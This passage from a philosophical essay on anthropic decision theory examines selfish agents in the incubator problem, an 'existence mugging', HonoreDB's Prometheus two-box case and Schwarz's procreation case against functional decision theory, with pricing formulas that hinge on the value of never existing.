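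The two kinds of selfishness in Armstrong's later paper don't require this change if the machine again chooses at random between Jack and Roger on heads and assigns the rooms at random on tails. There is a one in four chance that the coin lands heads and Jack is alone in Room 1, and the same chance that it lands tails and he is in Room 1. A physically selfish Jack therefore plans to pay up to 50 cents if he hears that he is in Room 1, and he still wants to when he hears it. A psychologically selfish Jack plans to pay up to 33 cents, and he also keeps to his plan if he still counts Roger as himself in a world where only Roger exists.

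But 33 cents is an odd price. The machine could make the person in Room 1 first and toss the coin later to decide whether to make another. A psychologically selfish person who knew she was in Room 1 would then pay only 33 cents for a ticket on a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet. This resembles a standard objection to the self-sampling assumption, that it seems to give people acausal powers. Beluga credits this objection to Bostrom himself.

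Wei Dai also gave an example in which everyone exists from the start. Someone privately tosses a coin, then tells 99 people how it landed and one person the opposite. You are selfish, and you hear "tails". Intuitively, you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. But suppose you average the gains of everyone who might be you, meaning everyone who heard "tails". If each pays *x* dollars for a ticket, the average gain is 1 − *x* on tails, when 99 people heard "tails", and −*x* on heads, when one person did. You would then pay at most 50 cents, as if you had heard nothing.

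Wei Dai concluded that someone who reasoned this way would never change her betting odds unless her evidence ruled out a possible world. In an infinite universe where everything possible happens somewhere, she would never change them at all. Armstrong replied that averaging over all hundred people gives the right price of 99 cents, and that someone who averages over fewer must allow for how much more often people hear "tails" when it is true. I think the example refutes averaging over everyone with the same evidence. It is a weaker objection to psychological selfishness, because each of the hundred people exists whether the coin lands heads or tails and can care about herself.

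### Whether a selfish agent can be updateless

Wei Dai thinks selfish values in general don't fit updateless theory well. An updateless agent ranks policies by one fixed set of values over whole worlds, but "my money" refers to different people's money depending on who is speaking. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Her values could depend only on what she perceives, so that she wants pleasant experiences for whoever is having hers.
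- She could have fixed values over worlds, with a detailed description of herself built in when she is created.
- She could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made it too.

The first and third designs both lead the agent to refuse Omega, and neither is reflectively consistent, because each gives her a reason to rewrite herself. Wei Dai illustrates this for the first design with someone who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, she wants that copy to choose the two units, since both copies will be her future selves, but it will choose the one unit. She would therefore rewrite herself before being copied. A person made by the incubator never has that opportunity.

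The second design is reflectively consistent, but Wei Dai doubts that it describes humans, because humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter thought a detailed description was unnecessary, because a person's values could point to whoever has them. The commenter compared this to a number that gives a position in a computer's files and keeps referring to the same data as long as it stays on that computer. In the incubator, such a pointer can pick out Jack if he exists, but not in a world with only Roger. Physical selfishness treats that world as neutral, while psychological selfishness points to Roger.

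The third design resembles the person who learns that she is in Room 1. As long as Jack and Roger have made the same observations, each cares about both. They become selfish towards each other only when one learns something the other hasn't. Wei Dai suggests that a human agent might regard this change in her values as a mistake and want to undo it. But if she undid every such change back to before her first observation, she would care about everyone and no longer be selfish.

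Armstrong replied that selfishness isn't well defined until we say how the agent values every possible world, including those where she doesn't exist. Then updateless theory can give her a price. She might treat all worlds where she doesn't exist as equally good, which gives a price of 67 cents, or care in those worlds about whoever most resembles her, which gives 50 cents. In a footnote to his paper, Armstrong writes that he now thinks selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so.

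Armstrong's critic in the discussion asked why Jack should care about a lookalike only when Jack himself doesn't exist, and what Jack should do if two people resembled him equally. Armstrong answered that he was describing a possible set of values and wasn't claiming that anyone should have it. He compared it to how people might feel about being duplicated. If one duplicate joined a silly religion and the other lived as the original would have wanted, he said, many people would decide that the second was their true self and do everything for it. The critic accepted that this made the view intuitive enough for a person to hold, but still preferred 67 cents.

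## When the choice itself affects whether the chooser exists

In the incubator, the coin toss alone determines who exists, and the people created can win or lose only money. A predictor could instead make a person's existence depend on what she would choose. To find her maximum price for such a bet, we have to know how good or bad it would be for her never to exist.

### A mugging whose prize is existence

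We can construct an example to isolate this question, similar to some that contributors to LessWrong have discussed. Omega tosses a coin before the agent exists. On tails it creates her whatever she would do, tells her how the coin landed and asks her for *c*. On heads it creates her only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails, and then it asks her for nothing. Let *v* be the value to her of existing with all her money and *C* the value of never existing, both in dollars. If Omega never errs, the two policies are worth:

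Pay if asked: *hv* + (1 − *h*)(*v* − *c*)

Refuse if asked: *hC* + (1 − *h*)*v*

These are equal when

*c* = *h*(*v* − *C*) / (1 − *h*)

This is the price from the ordinary mugging with *v* − *C* in place of the prize *R*. With a fair coin and *v* = $500, it depends entirely on *C*:

| Value of never existing | Maximum price |
|---|---|
| −$500 | $1,000 |
| $0 | $500 |
| $250 | $250 |
| $500 | $0 |

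If *C* is higher than *v*, she would rather never exist, and Omega would have to pay her to adopt the policy of paying.

The price can also exceed the value of her life. If *C* is zero and heads has a probability of three quarters, she would commit to paying up to $1,500. At that price, her life on tails is worth −$1,000, which is worse than never existing, but she accepts that risk for a better chance of the $500 life on heads.

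An agent who updates still pays nothing, as in Nesov's version. As in the incubator, rewriting herself comes too late to raise the price she is willing to pay.

### What never existing is worth

*C* cancelled in the earlier bets because nobody's choice affected who existed. Armstrong's physically selfish Jack, for example, has a one in four chance of never existing whether he would buy the ticket or refuse it. In the existence mugging, someone who would pay is certain to exist, while someone who would refuse has a probability *h* of never existing. *C* therefore appears only in the value of refusing and can't cancel.

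The commitment question therefore has no answer until we fix *C*, and there is no earlier self whose opinion could fix it. Imagining a planner who shares the agent's values doesn't help, because we would still have to tell the planner how the agent values never existing. We can't infer this from the agent's ordinary choices, because *C* cancels whenever her options leave her chance of existing unchanged. We can't infer it from her fear of death either. HonoreDB's *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), a LessWrong post, mentions people who would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. HonoreDB disagrees with them and prefers a universe that includes HonoreDB.

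One might also hold that *C* is undefined, because if the chooser never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was good or bad. The formula then gives no price, rather than a price of zero.

A benevolent maker could use its own moral views instead. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. A maker who accepted this would see no benefit in the extra creation on heads and would want to spare the person on tails the payment, so it would set the price at zero. A total utilitarian maker would count the new life as a gain of $500 and set the price at $500. But the asymmetry concerns what others have moral reason to do, and it doesn't determine how much the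 created person should value having been created.

### Prometheus and his two boxes

In HonoreDB's post, Omega offers you two boxes that each contain $100. You may take both boxes or only Box B, and your choice has no other consequences. Omega then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus looked through blueprints for possible human embryos and created only those he guessed would grow into people who take just Box B. His predictions were very good but not perfect.

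Unlike Omega in the existence mugging, Prometheus tosses no coin, and everyone he creates faces the choice. Suppose he judges each kind of blueprint correctly with probability *q*, and let *v* now be the value of a life that includes the money from both boxes. If the box she would leave behind contains *c*, the policies are worth:

Take one box: *q*(*v* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*C*

Take both boxes: (1 − *q*)*v* + *qC*

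The most she would leave behind is

*c* = (2*q* − 1)(*v* − *C*) / *q*

With *v* = $500, *C* = 0 and *q* = 0.9, this is about $444. She would leave HonoreDB's $100 behind as long as Prometheus was right more than about 56% of the time. If she thinks never existing is as good as a $500 life, she takes both boxes however accurate he is.

HonoreDB suggests thinking of existence as something else in Box B, alongside the $100. The box contains your existence if you would take it alone but not if you would take both, so existence plays the role that the million dollars plays in Newcomb's problem. One commenter appealed to reflective consistency to argue for taking one box, since an agent who could have committed herself before Prometheus read her blueprint would have committed to that. Nobody could actually have made this commitment. Another commenter doubted that there was any point in promising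 to honour your own non-existence, since no version of you would be there to keep the promise.

The case for taking both boxes is that everyone who faces the choice exists, and those who take both boxes leave with $200 instead of $100. To make the drawback of one-boxing more vivid, the commenter ArisKatsaris replaced it with horrible self-mutilation and replaced two-boxing with taking a million dollars. In this version, Prometheus creates only people who he thinks will mutilate themselves. If he is right 99.99% of the time, about 10,000 people will do so for each one who takes the money. ArisKatsaris would take the money, and saw no reason to care how rare such people are.

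The policy argument implies that one should choose mutilation here whenever a mutilated life is sufficiently better than never existing. Raising the stakes, as in Leong's example of Omega demanding a hand, shows how much someone who accepts the argument may have to give up, but it doesn't refute the argument.

### An updateless case for both boxes

A commenter thought that even an updateless agent should take both boxes. The commenter relied on a summary of the theory in which the agent considers every copy of herself that faces the same decision in any possible world, and makes the choice that gives those copies the most utility, weighted by the probabilities of their worlds. If she takes both boxes, so do all the copies Prometheus made, and each gets $200, compared with $100 each if she takes one. Copies he never made face no decision, and her choice doesn't change the fact that they don't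 exist.

This calculation treats the set of existing copies as fixed, although Prometheus decides which copies to create by predicting what they would choose. With the figures above, a created person's life is worth $500 if she takes both boxes and $400 if she takes one. But a blueprint for someone who takes both boxes has only a 10% chance of becoming a person, so that policy is worth $50, compared with $360 for taking one box. An updateless agent who uses the probabilities from before Prometheus made his judgement should therefore take one box, unless she values never existing at more than $387.50.

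The commenter distinguished this case from counterfactual mugging, where the agent exists on both heads and tails and so must count both outcomes. But Omega asks for money only on tails, so if we count only agents who actually face the choice, we leave out the winner on heads and the price falls to zero in the mugging too. The commenter later noticed that the argument also seemed to favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and conceded that taking one box might be right after all, but still suspected that non-existence makes a difference.

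I think the suspicion is reasonable if it is about *C*, because someone who declines to assign a value to never existing can't compare the two policies as wholes. She can compare only what happens to the people who exist under each policy, and those people do better if they take both boxes.

Another commenter said that total utilitarians want to take one box and average utilitarians want to take both. This is right for total utilitarians if no one else is born in place of a person whose blueprint Prometheus rejects. An average utilitarian sees no value in adding a life that is exactly average, so she would rather have the extra $100 if she exists. But if her life would be much better than other people's, adding it raises the average, so she also has a reason to take one box.

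### Natural selection in place of Prometheus

HonoreDB then replaces Prometheus with evolution by natural selection. You exist because your ancestors had children, and you inherited your dispositions from them. If taking one box can in some sense make it more likely that Prometheus created you, perhaps having many children can make it more likely that evolution produced you. The same argument would support cheating, or worse, whenever that would give you more descendants. HonoreDB concluded that an agent who values having existed should make some sacrifices for it, balanced against everything else she cares about, and then asked readers to refute the essay.

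Many commenters replied that evolution doesn't predict anything. It preserves the genes of people who had children, and someone who decides against having them still exists. HonoreDB answered that a predictor doesn't need to understand what it is doing. In Newcomb's problem, Omega could decide whether to fill the box by finding the past player who most resembles you and predicting that you will make the same choice. If you and that player would make the same choice 95% of the time, taking one box is worth $950,000 and taking both is worth about $51,000, as with any 95% accurate predictor.

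The commenter who worked out these figures pointed out that the case is different when the similar people are your parents, because you already know that they had you. They might share your disposition 95% of the time, but your decision can't change your confidence that you were born. One reply was that the same reasoning would favour taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see the million dollars before she chooses. That counts against the reasoning only if one would leave the $1,000 behind in that problem.

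Another commenter compared the case to the smoking lesion. Genes for resisting instinct would have made a person's ancestors less likely to reproduce, and they make her more likely to resist now. Her resisting is evidence about which genes she has but doesn't change them. Another participant thought the lesion was linked only to the urge to smoke, whereas reproduction is linked to the final decision. One reply was that her decision affects whether she passes on her genes, not whether she inherited them.

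Even an agent who accepts HonoreDB's argument should make only very small sacrifices. The limit depends on how much less likely she would have been to exist if she were disposed to refuse. If the difference is one part in a million, she should give up at most a millionth of *v* − *C*. One commenter argued that her disposition is linked to her existence only to the extent that her ancestors decided for the same reasons as she does. Few of them can have been thinking about decision theory when they had children. Another commenter described a planet where the argument might work, because conditions stay almost the same for an immense number of generations and nobody can pass messages to later ones.

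ArisKatsaris suggested using parents instead of evolution, and HonoreDB came to prefer this example. Suppose a mother had a child only because she was 99.9% sure it would support the Boston Celtics. A commenter asked whether the child must now support the team in order to have existed, and thought the idea insane. HonoreDB noted that the argument would also provide a way to make an AI want to fulfil its creators' intentions.

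Even on the policy view, the mother's confidence gives the child a reason to support the Celtics only if it depended on the child's disposition. If she would have been equally confident about a child who grew up to hate them, the child's disposition made no difference to its chance of being born, so it gives up nothing by refusing to support them. Prometheus, by contrast, can tell the two kinds of people apart because he reads the blueprint.

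### Schwarz's procreation case

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's theory with a case about parenthood. You know that having children would make your life miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, there would be a significant probability that you wouldn't exist. You would rather live miserably than never exist, so the theory tells you to have children. An agent who follows causal decision theory in your position has no children and is much happier.

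Let *r* be the probability that you wouldn't exist if the theory advised against having children, and suppose you would certainly exist if it advised in favour. Having children reduces the value of your life from *v* to *v* − *c*, and the theory recommends it as long as

*c* < *r*(*v* − *C*)

With *v* = $500, *C* = 0 and *r* = 0.6, you should accept a loss of up to $300. Schwarz argues that this loss may not bring you any benefit that results from your own disposition. You are supposing that the theory gives different advice to everyone who has ever followed it, including your father.

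One commenter objected that the case leads to an infinite regress. Your father had children only because his own father would otherwise have had none, and so on back to some ancestor who had no such reason. If that ancestor followed the theory and wanted to avoid misery, he had no children, so none of his descendants exist. Another argued that your father can't have faced your choice, since his existence didn't depend on his decision the way yours does.

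Schwarz replied that in his example you only have reason to believe your father faced the same choice, and that none of his cases assumes certainty about what other people did. This seems enough to save the example. The family could begin with a man who wrongly believed that his father had followed the theory in the same situation. He would reason as you do and have a child, who could then correctly believe the same of him.

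Another objection is that the comparison is unfair. Since your father followed functional decision theory, your decision is linked to his only if you follow it too. So the causal agent chooses between a happy life and a miserable one, while the functional agent chooses between a miserable life and a serious risk of never existing. Heighn, who defends functional decision theory, argued on these grounds that the case punishes people for following it rather than for what they decide. omnizoid replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that these people could do better by following causal decision theory. Heighn answered that changing theories wasn't one of the options in the case.

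A fairer version would give each agent a father who used the agent's own theory. The causal father would then have had no children, so the causal agent would probably not exist, while the functional agent would exist and be miserable. But we can't say which does better without a value for *C*. If a miserable life is worth $200, the functional agent does better than someone who never exists if *C* is zero, and worse if *C* is $300. Schwarz stipulated that you value even a miserable existence above none, which settles the comparison for an agent with that preference but not for one who is indifferent to never having existed.

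### Whether existence is still at stake

Omnizoid and Heighn also discussed a creator who makes only people who it predicts will cut off their own legs. These people would most like to exist with legs, but would rather exist without them than not exist. Heighn thinks they should cut off their legs, because the creator runs each person's decision procedure in its head before deciding whether to make her. If that procedure chose to keep the legs, she would never exist. Omnizoid thinks people make decisions only after they exist, and by then their existence is certain whatever they choose.

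The two sides can agree that someone who exists can't cause herself never to have existed, and that her disposition may still have affected whether the creator made her. They disagree about whether she should evaluate her choice from a standpoint where her existence was still unsettled. An updateless agent does, because she doesn't update on her own existence, just as she doesn't update on the news that the coin landed tails.

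A commenter under *You're in Newcomb's Box* gave a reason to distrust updating on one's own existence. If an observation makes us more confident of something, the opposite observation should make us less confident, but nobody ever observes that she doesn't exist. Another commenter replied that you are updating on what Omega told you about Prometheus, which could have been different. This answers part of the worry, but not the part about existence, because nobody Prometheus declined to make could have heard Omega say so.

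The chooser also has less reason to respect an earlier standpoint here than in other predictor problems. One of omnizoid's readers suggested replacing the procreation case with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. Omnizoid replied that the hitchhiker already exists before the rescue and has a chance to act rationally then. Once in town, she can see paying as keeping to her own earlier plan, but a person made by Prometheus had no earlier plan to keep to.

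Her existence might really be unsettled if Prometheus predicts by simulating people. One of omnizoid's commenters thought that the main question was whether someone can be mistaken about existing in the real world. Suppose Prometheus predicts perfectly by running one simulation of each candidate, and let *s* be your probability of being the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes him to create a real person whose life is worth *v* − *c*. If you are already real, it only costs you *c*. A causal agent who cares about the real person as herself would leave behind up to

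*c* = *s*(*v* − *C*)

With *s* = 1/2, *v* = $500 and *C* = 0, that is $250. This agent updates on everything she knows and still has a reason to take one box, but we need to know *C* for her as well. One commenter said that being created in the real world was worth nothing to them and that they wouldn't mind the simulation ending. They would take both boxes even on this assumption. Natural selection involves no such simulations, so this argument gives nobody a reason to have more children.

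### A perfect predictor and a person who refuses

HonoreDB allows Prometheus to make mistakes, so someone who takes both boxes exists because he made one. If he were perfect, nobody he created would take both boxes. The claim that people who take both boxes leave with more money would then compare the people he created with an empty group.

The description of a problem can be consistent even if one of the choices would contradict it. One commenter said that even if Omega were omniscient and had created only people who would take one box, they would take both and prove Omega wrong. They thought that if this contradicted the description, the problem had been paradoxical from the start. But the description implies that the person will take one box, for whatever reason, so a causal agent who is certain that she will follow her theory must doubt what Omega has told her. If she believes Omega,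 she must expect to act against her theory.

This doesn't show that taking one box is rational. If a perfect Prometheus created only people who would make an arithmetical mistake, everyone he created would make it, and it would still be a mistake. Defenders of one-boxing also need to claim that a choice is better when people disposed to make it are more likely to exist, and that depends on how their lives compare with *C*.

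In the existence mugging, someone can refuse a perfect Omega without implying that it made an error or that she doesn't exist, because Omega creates her on tails whatever she would do. Her refusal implies only that she would never have existed if the coin had landed heads. She can accept this and keep her money, either because she considers only the outcome she is in or because she doesn't mind the thought of never having existed. An observer couldn't tell from her refusal which reason she had.
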